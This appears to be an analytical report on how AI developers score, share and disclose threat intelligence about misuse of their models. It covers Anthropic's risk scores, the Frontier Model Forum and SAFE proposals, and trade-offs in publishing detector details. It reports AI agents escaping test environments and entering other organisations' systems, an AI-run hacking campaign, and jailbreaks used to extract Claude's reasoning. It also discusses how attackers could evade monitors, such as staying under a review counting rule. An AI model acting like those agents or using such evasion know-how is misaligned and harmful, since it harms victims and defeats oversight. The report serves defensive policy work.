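Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had improved its cyber classifiers in response to GTG-1002. This change came in the second half of the study period. The risk score depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a more sensitive classifier might raise the score for the same behaviour.

However, the types of activity also changed. Searching for user accounts inside a network, which usually happens after a break-in, became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits the authors' explanation that attackers are using AI at later stages, but better detection of those stages could also explain it. The changes are modest, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. The study is reasonable evidence that some attackers use AI inside the networks they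 break into, but much weaker evidence that the share who do so has nearly doubled.

Anthropic calculates a score between 0 and 100 by adding ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The authors give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a score of zero because there is no malicious intent, but a safety team would want to know about the exploit.

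Adding has a drawback too. Take two invented accounts, with each part scored out of 100 and given equal weight.

| Account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Average | Multiplied, as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a dangerous exploit | 0 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal group that got little help | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.045 |

Both accounts score 50 when the parts are averaged, but they call for different responses. The model gave the novice too much help. The safeguards mostly worked against the criminal group, and the main concern is what the group does elsewhere. Anyone using the scores needs to see the parts as well as the total. A score is meant to measure how concerning a case is, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

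A fixed cut-off can also exaggerate a change. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would move the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%. That rise is meaningful, but it sounds less dramatic than saying that a majority of attackers became risky within a year.

The study also found that the 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers in a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The authors call this activity the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Their wording suggests that the score already gives it extra weight, which would account for some of the gap.

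### Behaviour without an ATT&CK number

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet its ATT&CK profile of 30 techniques across 13 tactics was similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The number of techniques isn't a good guide to skill either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

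The group was unusual because Claude linked the techniques, decided what to do next and carried out most of the steps itself. ATT&CK has no technique ID for any of this. All 13,873 observations in the study match techniques in ATT&CK, but the researchers collected them by looking for those techniques, so the match doesn't show that the catalogue is complete.

Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, as Microsoft was in early 2024. New technique numbers would help investigators at AI companies compare cases, because those investigators can read the prompts and see who made each decision. The numbers would help an attacked company less, because its logs might show that someone signed in, searched for accounts and copied a database, but not whether a person or a model chose those steps.

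In The Stack, djnn asked, among other questions, how an incident-response team could recognise an AI agent on its network. Anthropic didn't answer this in its report, and an ATT&CK number alone wouldn't be enough to identify one. Speed is one possible clue, since Anthropic inferred that Claude was working autonomously partly from request rates of several operations per second. But Anthropic had records of the whole campaign, while each victim saw only part of the activity, and ordinary scanning tools are fast too.

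### How Google and OpenAI compare

Google has an advantage over most AI developers because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can study victims' systems as well as its own model's records. Google's November 2026 report describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one such system attacked software flaws without human input. Defenders could protect themselves without indicators by installing existing patches for those flaws.

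A year earlier, Google had described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompts Gemini to rewrite its code, probably to escape detectors that look for fixed signatures. Google judged that it was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's network. GTG-20006's agents also kept changing their malware, but they rebuilt it before sending it out, where no victim could see this happen. PROMPTFLUX has to contact Gemini while it runs, so a company could look for scripts doing this on computers that have no reason to use Gemini, and the search would keep working however often the code changed.

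Google also restricted the indicators for its report on late 2025 to registered users, according to iAfrica. A small company can register without negotiating an agreement, so this approach reaches more defenders than the private sharing Klein described, but fewer than a public list would.

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI matched attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, as The Stack noted when it criticised Anthropic for not doing so a month later. OpenAI also gave some idea of the attackers' skill, for example by judging some prototypes for controlling infected computers to be basic and typical of malware of low to medium maturity. Defenders can use this assessment to decide how worried to be, but they can't search their systems for it.

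OpenAI's reports on influence operations include other kinds of traces, such as the hashtag used in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A social media company can search for a hashtag, but the results will also include ordinary people who used it, so a hashtag is better for starting an investigation than for deciding whom to ban.

A useful entry for the freight fraudster's domain could fit on two lines. The first would give the domain, its purpose, and the dates on which the provider first and last saw it. The second would give T1566, the ATT&CK number for phishing, and advise companies to use passkeys. From the dates, the freight company's engineer would know how far back to search, and an engineer reading the entry a year later would know that the domain might now belong to someone else.

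## Threat-intelligence partnerships: what is shared, with whom

The freight company's engineer can use an entry about the fraudster's domain only if it reaches her. Developers often share such information privately with a few organisations, then mention this in a threat report with a stock phrase like OpenAI's "where appropriate, share insights with partners". A reader can't tell from that phrase who received the information, what it contained, how soon it arrived, what the recipients could do with it or whether it helped anyone.

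These details could matter a great deal in the case of the Cambodian scam network. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared "relevant indicators with industry partners and relevant authorities", without naming any of them. Some of the network's conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts by people forced to work in the scams. OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances, but if those people were captives, their safety may have depended on which authorities it contacted and how quickly. The network may also have been in touch with hundreds of targets, and OpenAI doesn't mention warning any of them.

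### How a private warning travels

Private sharing usually starts with an agreement on who can take part, what they can send and what recipients can use it for. The limits on use matter most when the participants are competitors. A rival developer that receives details of the freight fraudster's three accounts should use them to look for him on its own service, not to study the first developer's customers.

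The sender then marks the information to show how widely it may be shared. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
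| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Whether the freight company gets a warning could depend on the label. Suppose the company buys its email service from the provider that received the domain. Under AMBER, the provider can tell the company which employees received the fraudster's message. Under AMBER+STRICT, the provider can block the domain in its own filters but needs permission from whoever shared the domain to warn the company. The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, so any penalty for ignoring them has to come from the agreement.

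An investigator might email a single domain to an analyst she knows. Companies that exchange thousands of indicators use automated feeds in a standard format that security software can read directly, such as STIX. Feeds are faster but often include less explanation. For example, a recipient who saw only the ShinyHunters affiliate's fake French police domain would probably take it for phishing bait.

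Recipients can also send back information that the investigator would otherwise miss. The email provider might reply that the domain appeared in messages to 14 companies and that the same server hosts two more fake login pages. It might also report that the domain belongs to a small business whose website the fraudster hacked, in which case everyone who blocked it should eventually unblock it.

Notifying victims is a separate task, and a developer may know a target only as a name in a conversation or a network address that belongs to a hosting company. An unexpected email from an AI company about stolen passwords also looks much like phishing, so it can help to contact victims through a national cybersecurity agency or a security firm they already use. Anthropic did not disclose how many of the organisations affected by GTG-1002 it notified, or how long this took.

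### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The best-documented arrangement among AI developers is a voluntary information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot and can share three categories of information.

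| Category | The forum's examples | A case that would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | The requests that got Claude to reveal its reasoning |
| Threats of unauthorised access to models, or of manipulating them | Threat actors, ways of attacking, cyber-threat indicators | The theft of AI keys by criminals linked to ShinyHunters |
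| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, model autonomy | Claude Opus 5 drafting a complete orthopoxvirus grant application |

Much of what appears in threat reports fits none of these categories well. The freight fraudster's pose as a security trainer might count as a jailbreak. His domain probably wouldn't qualify, because the second category covers attacks on AI models, and he was using a model to attack a freight company. Most scams and influence operations also fall outside that category. A developer's report that it shared a scammer's indicators with partners therefore doesn't establish that it did so under this agreement. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, belongs to the forum, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it received the lead about the Cambodian network.

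Recipients may use the information in nine ways, all limited to safety and security. They can improve threat detection, misuse monitoring and safeguards, fix weaknesses in their own systems, and prepare for incidents. They can also use it in model evaluations, safety research, internal policy and the safety training of new models. The list doesn't include warning victims. A member could perhaps justify a warning as part of threat detection, but the forum could settle the question by adding warnings to the list.

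After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But the forum gives no figures or examples, so its claim could mean that all six companies fixed serious weaknesses or that a few made minor changes to their tests.

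The forum keeps the scope narrow so that shared information reaches the teams who can act on it. It argues that a vague mandate can overload people with low-value information and still fail to reach those who most need to know. That is a good reason to limit the subjects, but not to limit membership to a few large companies. The operator of the chikungunya platform sent its riskiest prompts to more permissive models, and the companies behind such models may have the greatest need for a warning. The pilot includes no Chinese developers, nor the French developer Mistral. The forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

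### Why the forum separates sharing from reporting

The forum's brief, published in May 2026, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, generally because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. In the freight case, telling a rival developer about the domain is information sharing, closing the accounts is incident response, and there is probably no incident reporting.

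According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing group exposes them to reporting requirements. Suppose a developer tells the group on Monday about a strange event it has barely begun to investigate. If a regulator could later treat that message as proof that the developer knew of a reportable incident, the legal deadline for reporting it might run from Monday. The developer's lawyers would advise it to wait until it was sure, so the other members would get the warning later or not at all.

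The forum's members are the companies that would have to file these reports, so it has an interest in keeping the requirements narrow. The forum offers no example of a company that withheld a warning for this reason. There is also evidence that existing requirements are too weak. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents involving AI agents through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

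Lawmakers could address both concerns by basing the duty to report on the event itself. A company would have to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its partners, while telling them about a near miss would create no new duty. The forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better. It also warns that short deadlines set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause can produce unreliable reports.

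### A draft exchange with deadlines

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) deals with this last problem by asking for several reports in stages. It would collect confidential reports about incidents involving AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive linked the proposal to cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. One of the victims, the AI platform Hugging Face, helped draft the proposal with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat. The draft came out on 4 August 2026 with the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited comments from anyone interested.

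According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an agent enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials. The proposal includes a timetable.

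| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on fixes |

The 30-day deadline has a large exception that would let members delay publication because of "security, legal and investigative constraints". The deadline would still give outsiders a date after which they could ask why nothing had appeared.

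SAFE mostly concerns agents that go wrong while working for their own operators, so it would not cover the freight fraudster. It might cover the GTG-1002 campaign, because Claude entered other organisations' systems without authorisation and, under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". If the rules had applied, Anthropic's first public report would have been due in October 2025, several weeks before Anthropic published it.

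Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. Pilots have a strong reason to use NASA's system because American regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SAFE would offer companies no such formal protection. The alliance behind it expects the security industry's habit of sharing to be enough, and another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback".

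However, some of the companies with the most to disclose don't belong to the alliance. OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside it in September (The Stack, *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*), and Google was absent when it launched in July (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects and is meant to keep any single vendor from controlling it. SAFE was still a proposal at that point (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026, *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*), and the alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

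If SAFE goes ahead, it could turn confidential reports into public detection rules, tests and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests, among other measures, blocking network connections by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permissions are unclear. A small company could adopt these measures without joining SAFE or learning whose agent had failed.

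### The Paris Call's promise of alerts

Governments and companies made a much vaguer promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and says the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), is dated a day later. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

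The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alerts essential, but they only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline and named no body to receive alerts, so a developer that discovered a serious attack on 10 November would still have had to send its warning through existing channels.

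As part of the promise, the signatories want to align how they classify incidents. This could still be useful, because it would help recipients sort warnings and readers compare different companies' reports.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. Only Microsoft signed the Paris Call and belongs to both the forum's pilot and the alliance behind SAFE.

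| Company | Frontier Model Forum pilot | Alliance behind SAFE | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Not at launch | No |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes |

### An American law that keeps expiring

In the United States, companies that share threat data rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It authorises them to share with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from public-records requests and a safeguard for legal privilege among the law's protections. The law also protects competitors that exchange threat intelligence from antitrust claims, according to Morrison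 Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. This matters to AI developers because an agreement between rivals about which customers to shut out could otherwise look like collusion.

Congress has repeatedly let the law expire or come close to expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives feared the government was receiving less threat information as a result. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and on 3 February the president signed a renewal until 30 September. Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) reported in September that the House had approved a further extension, to 11 December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) pointed out that such short extensions make it hard for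 companies to plan long term.

The first lapse covered most of the time between Anthropic's discovery of GTG-1002 and its public report, which came out the day after the law was revived. Anthropic still shared the indicators privately, so a lapse doesn't stop all sharing. It may make companies slower to share or more selective, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

The law also covers only part of what AI developers might want to share. It is about cybersecurity, so it covers the freight fraudster's domain but probably not a biologist's prompts about bird flu or a list of fake news articles. A developer sharing those would have to rely on contracts and general law. The law requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, which partly protects ordinary users whose details appear in an investigation.

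The law had the Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system to receive indicators shared with the government and distribute them. Newer AI-specific channels are less developed. SAFE would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", and the forum is still planning how it will share with governments. When a threat report mentions "authorities", readers therefore can't assume any particular agency or procedure.

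### Closed circles and the companies outside them

Private sharing has several advantages. Companies are more willing to reveal an unfinished investigation or an embarrassing weakness when they know who will read it. Private sharing is also faster. An analyst can send a domain to a colleague in minutes, whereas Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the campaign. Partners may also need details that the public usually doesn't, such as which airline attackers broke into.

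Sharing with a small group works best when its members can protect people outside it. After Anthropic alerted them, Apple and Google could remove the fake dating apps for all users. An email provider that learns of the freight fraudster's domain can block it for thousands of customers who have never heard of him.

But blocking the domain doesn't help the clerk who typed her password into the page on 5 March. Her employer still needs to know, but it may run its own email server or use a provider outside the group. Small companies are the least likely to have the kind of sharing agreement that Klein described after GTG-1002, and many have no security staff to negotiate one.

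Trust and speed are better reasons for giving partners a head start than for permanent secrecy. A developer could send the domain to its partners on the first day, give them a week or two to act and warn victims, and then publish it. It could keep the airline's name private for as long as the airline wished. This is close to SAFE's sequence of confidential reports followed by public ones, but with a shorter wait for details that soon become outdated.

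Outsiders also can't easily judge how much good private sharing does. Some successes are known: Microsoft's alerts led OpenAI to hacking groups in 2024, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about an influence operation, and WhatsApp's lead exposed the Cambodian network. These cases are good evidence that a tip can lead to a ban. But companies have little reason to write about tips that arrived too late or went unread, so the published cases can't show how often sharing works.

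### Facts that a provider could publish

A provider could answer most of these questions without revealing a single indicator:

- the names of its partners, or at least how many there are of each kind, such as email providers and government agencies
- the kinds of information it sends, and whether recipients can warn their own customers
- the usual time from confirming misuse to telling partners, and from identifying a victim to warning them
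- how many victims it identified and how many it managed to reach
- how often recipients replied, and how often the information was new to them
- how many tips it received, and in how many cases its own detectors had already flagged the activity

The last figure would also help readers to estimate the detectors' recall. For the freight fraudster, an invented entry might read:

> We confirmed the fraud on 7 March. On 9 March we sent one domain and details of three accounts to an email provider and another AI developer, and allowed both to warn their customers. The email provider had not seen the domain before and found it in messages to 14 companies. The other AI developer found no matching accounts. We warned the freight company the same day.

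The entry names nobody and contains nothing an attacker could use, but the freight company's engineer could see from it that the warning came four days after the clerk visited the fake page. A provider should be wary of just counting the indicators it has shared. If a group's agents keep rebuilding its malware, as GTG-20006's do, sharing the file hashes could add thousands to the total without making anyone safer.

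## Does publishing the details help attackers?

Attackers can read threat reports too. If a developer explained exactly how it catches phishing, the freight fraudster might use the explanation to avoid being caught. But secrecy also keeps the freight company from learning what the developer's safeguards miss.

Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem since the 19th century, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote that "the enemy knows the system." An army can replace a stolen key much faster than it can redesign a cipher, so it makes sense to rely only on the secrecy of the key.

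AI safeguards don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, which requires a system to stay secure even when attackers know how it works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Developers therefore have some reason to hide weaknesses they can't remove, but not to hide everything. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) examined when governments should share information that terrorists might use. They argued that the usual answer, that sharing is dangerous, is incomplete. It is also incomplete for AI safeguards, because secrecy harms defenders too.

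### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, examined how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. His 2004 paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
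|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: outsiders find and fix flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a hidden trap | Information sharing: a warning that both sides could use |

In Swire's model, the programmers' saying "no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" can both be right, in different settings.

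An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives three factors that determine how well secrecy works, which are whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share it with each other. In Swire's example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it, and he may warn his friends. Secrecy works best when every attack is like a first attack. Defenders can achieve this by moving the pits between attacks, just as an AI developer can retune a classifier.

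Secrecy seems unlikely to protect AI services well, because an attacker can send thousands of requests, see at once which ones the model answers, and tell others what worked. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

However, attackers have to test their methods on the developer's own servers, unless the developer has released the model for download. In *Security & Obscurity*, a criticism of Swire's paper, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that people looking for software flaws usually have complete control of the program and can run it as often as they like. He mentioned web applications as one of the few exceptions, and hosted AI models resemble them. Each failed attempt on a hosted model leaves a record that the developer can examine,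 and the attacker may lose an account.

Aitel also complained that Swire had neither proved his main principle nor defined what makes secrecy "effective". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) was friendlier, but warned that defenders struggle to estimate how much attackers learn and make bad decisions when they guess too low. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. His model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer needs to estimate than for producing an answer.

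### Pits and hidden cameras

Swire made an exception for surveillance methods, which he thought defenders should usually keep secret even when they are open about other kinds of security. His reason was that a trespasser discovers a pit by falling into it, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. He added that publishing a photograph from the camera could give it away, because the trespasser might work out its position from the angle. A detailed threat report could similarly help attackers work out how a detector operates.

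Some AI monitoring blocks requests, and some only flags them for review. When a classifier blocks a fraudster's request for a fake login page, he knows immediately and can try something else. If a detector quietly sends his account to a reviewer instead, he doesn't know he has been caught. Even if he is banned two weeks later, he can't tell whether his prompts, his payment card or his network address gave him away. Details of quiet detectors therefore stay secret longer than details of blocks. Keeping them secret also limits what a developer can tell users who appeal. The developer can name the rule a user broke without revealing much, but naming the signal that exposed him could help him avoid detection next time.

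The case for publishing also depends on who has to act on the information. According to the summary of Swire's paper, disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to improve their defences. A developer can retune its classifier for all users at once, so it doesn't need to publish the settings. But it can't search every company's email logs for the fraudster's domain, so those companies need to know the domain to search for it themselves.

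### Seven details, one at a time

The table applies Swire's two questions to the details that a developer might publish.

| Detail | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Almost none, and it may deter some | A little | Publish |
| Categories of misuse it watches for | Little | A lot, because they show what it leaves to others | Publish |
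| Recall at the threshold in use | Little, if the categories are broad | A lot | Publish |
| The exact threshold | Little for a score, a lot for a simple counting rule | Almost none | Withhold |
| Coverage gaps by product | A lot while the gap is open | A lot for affected customers | Depends mainly on how long the gap will last |
| Indicators of compromise | Some, because they show what investigators have found | A lot, while they are fresh | Publish once it won't harm an investigation |
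| Sample prompts | A lot if the wording still works | Some, and more for other developers | Publish the aim, withhold wording that works |

Anthropic published the categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in 2026. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. They allow many lower-risk requests and aren't meant to block harmless work such as log analysis. They don't cover scams without malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics these leave out.

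The freight fraudster's email contains no malware, so these classifiers probably aren't designed to detect it. He would learn this from the list, but he wouldn't learn whether another detector was monitoring for such emails. A company that uses Fable 5 would learn that it can't count on the cybersecurity classifiers to stop someone with a stolen key from writing them.

A sample prompt can show both what an attacker wanted and how they got past the safeguards. Readers usually need to know only what the attacker wanted. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic included just "a small sample" of the techniques that AI companies had used to extract Claude's reasoning. It described in general terms one technique that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had both used, although Anthropic was still introducing defences against it. Those two companies already knew the technique, but withholding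 the description might have kept others from learning it.

Other developers may need the exact wording of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. But a developer can share those examples privately. Anthropic did something similar in the fake dating app case. It told the public that the apps behaved differently while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and gave the platform-specific indicators to the two companies.

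### Recall without the threshold

Suppose a provider reports that its phishing detector has 75% recall at its current threshold. An engineer who reads this learns that the detector misses about a quarter of phishing emails, so she shouldn't rely on it alone. A fraudster learns the same thing, but not which emails it misses or how his own would score. Many combinations of detector and threshold could produce 75% recall, so he can't work out the settings from the figure.

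The threshold itself is much less useful to the engineer. A score threshold doesn't help the fraudster much either, unless he can see how the detector scores his requests. But a counting rule does help him, because if the developer reviews every account that gets five flags in a day, the fraudster can stop after four. The developer can keep that rule secret and still publish the recall it achieves.

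Anthropic has published a performance figure for a classifier without disclosing its threshold. After outside researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Customers can therefore expect more false alarms, but attackers don't learn where the boundary is. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure recall on real misuse.

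Very detailed performance figures can reveal too much. Suppose recall is 75% overall but only 20% for one type of request. If the developer published recall for 2,000 narrow types, attackers could search the table for the types with the lowest recall. Ten broad categories would give customers most of what they need without pointing to particular weaknesses.

Published recall could also help attackers choose between developers. If one reports 75% and another 40%, a fraudster will probably prefer the second. At first, this would harm the developer with weaker safeguards and the people its users attack, but publication would also give that developer a strong reason to improve.

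### Gaps that take a long time to close

When a developer can close a gap quickly, it can do so before publishing the details. Software companies and researchers have long used embargoes of a few months for this purpose, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Some gaps would take much longer to close. Closing the one left by zero data retention would mean changing a service that some customers chose because the developer doesn't keep their data. If the developer waits for a fix before disclosing the gap, customers could go a year or more without knowing about it, but disclosing it now would give attackers just as long to exploit it.

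Swire thought secrecy made sense when defenders had already fixed everything they could and disclosure would suggest no further improvements. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks similarly lets raters increase the severity when no fix is likely soon. But when the developer can't fix a weakness, its customers may still be able to protect themselves. For example, a business with zero data retention could keep its own logs or look for unusual use of its API keys.

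An invented example shows how the choice depends on what customers can do. Suppose a gap will stay open for 12 months. Ten groups already exploit it, and two more discover it at the end of each month. If the developer stays silent, the groups have 252 months of use between them:

10 × 12 + 2 × (11 + 10 + … + 1) = 252.

Suppose the developer publishes immediately and 30 more groups start using the gap at once, including all those who would have found it later. That makes 40 groups and 480 months of use. Publishing is still better if customers who hear about the gap can prevent at least 48% of the harm, assuming each month of use does the same damage. If the gap would last only one month, customers would have to prevent 75% of the harm. Secrecy protects more when the gap is short because attackers have less time to discover it themselves.

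A real developer would have to estimate all these numbers, and its own interests might influence the estimates. It could start with any evidence that attackers already use the gap. Anthropic had such evidence for several gaps it disclosed in its biological cases, including zero data retention and the weaker safeguards on older models. Disclosing a gap is riskier when only insiders are likely to know about it. In that case, the developer could first warn affected customers privately, but a warning to thousands of customers would probably leak.

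### What attackers learned without a report

Some attackers find weaknesses on their own. The AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests used a different technique in each and found some that worked. The operator of the platform that rerouted refused biology prompts wrote an automated test that failed if a prompt Claude normally rejects reached Claude.

Other companies adapted to bans and stronger safeguards. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. Zhipu's staff gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and switched to models they thought were less protected. They made that judgement without published recall figures.

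Secrecy does little to stop attackers who have the resources to test this much. In Zhipu's case, the strength of Fable's safeguards mattered more than whether Zhipu knew about them. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key.

But the cases don't show that secrecy is useless. The company behind the 12,000 requests had to do a lot of testing, which Anthropic could see. If a report had listed the techniques that worked, the company could have skipped the tests and been harder to spot. The cases also come from Anthropic's own investigations, so they leave out attackers who gave up early for lack of information and those who succeeded without Anthropic noticing.

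Well-funded AI companies don't tell us much about weaker attackers either. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. A published technique could help them succeed where they would otherwise fail.

Research on software flaws supports this concern. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and increased the risk of a first attack. This is good evidence against publishing jailbreaks that still work, though it is weaker for hosted AI models because a developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while software customers often have to install fixes themselves. The finding also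 concerns specific flaws, so it doesn't show that publishing a detector's overall recall would help anyone attack it.

The difference between strong and weak attackers may be shrinking. A weak attacker who gets stuck partway through an attack can now ask an AI model for help. Anthropic reports that lone operators have sustained hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and calls security through obscurity "no longer viable" for systems connected to the internet. Many jailbreaks are also easy to find. By combining simple public techniques, research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in two of four leading models.

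### Investigations, privacy and lawsuits

Developers may also withhold details to avoid alerting the people they are investigating. If the investigator published the fraudster's domain while she was still tracing his accounts, he could abandon them and start again. A ban can have the same effect, as Alibaba's switch to other accounts shows. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group, rather than banning them one at a time. The risk of alerting a target is a good reason to delay publishing indicators until the investigation is over, but it is rarely a reason to withhold recall figures covering thousands of cases over six months.

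Privacy is a better argument against publishing prompts. The conversations that Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, replayed through Claude included the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of its users. Many of them probably didn't know that their messages had reached Anthropic, and quoting those messages in a report would expose the users again. Error rates contain no such details, but a very small count, such as "one toxin researcher banned in Iceland", might identify someone, so a developer should combine small groups.

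Lawyers may also worry that candour will help people sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, though it later backed away from that position. But the fear of creating a record also gives developers a reason not to measure failures at all, which would be much worse than measuring them privately. Lawmakers could restrict the use of published error rates in court, but that might make it harder for people with genuine claims to win.

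Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later paper in which Swire separated the security motive for secrecy from the wish to beat competitors. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. A developer could lose customers by publishing a recall figure of 40%, even if the figure didn't help attackers. A developer that cites security as its reason for withholding a detail should be able to explain, at least in general terms, how an attacker would use it.

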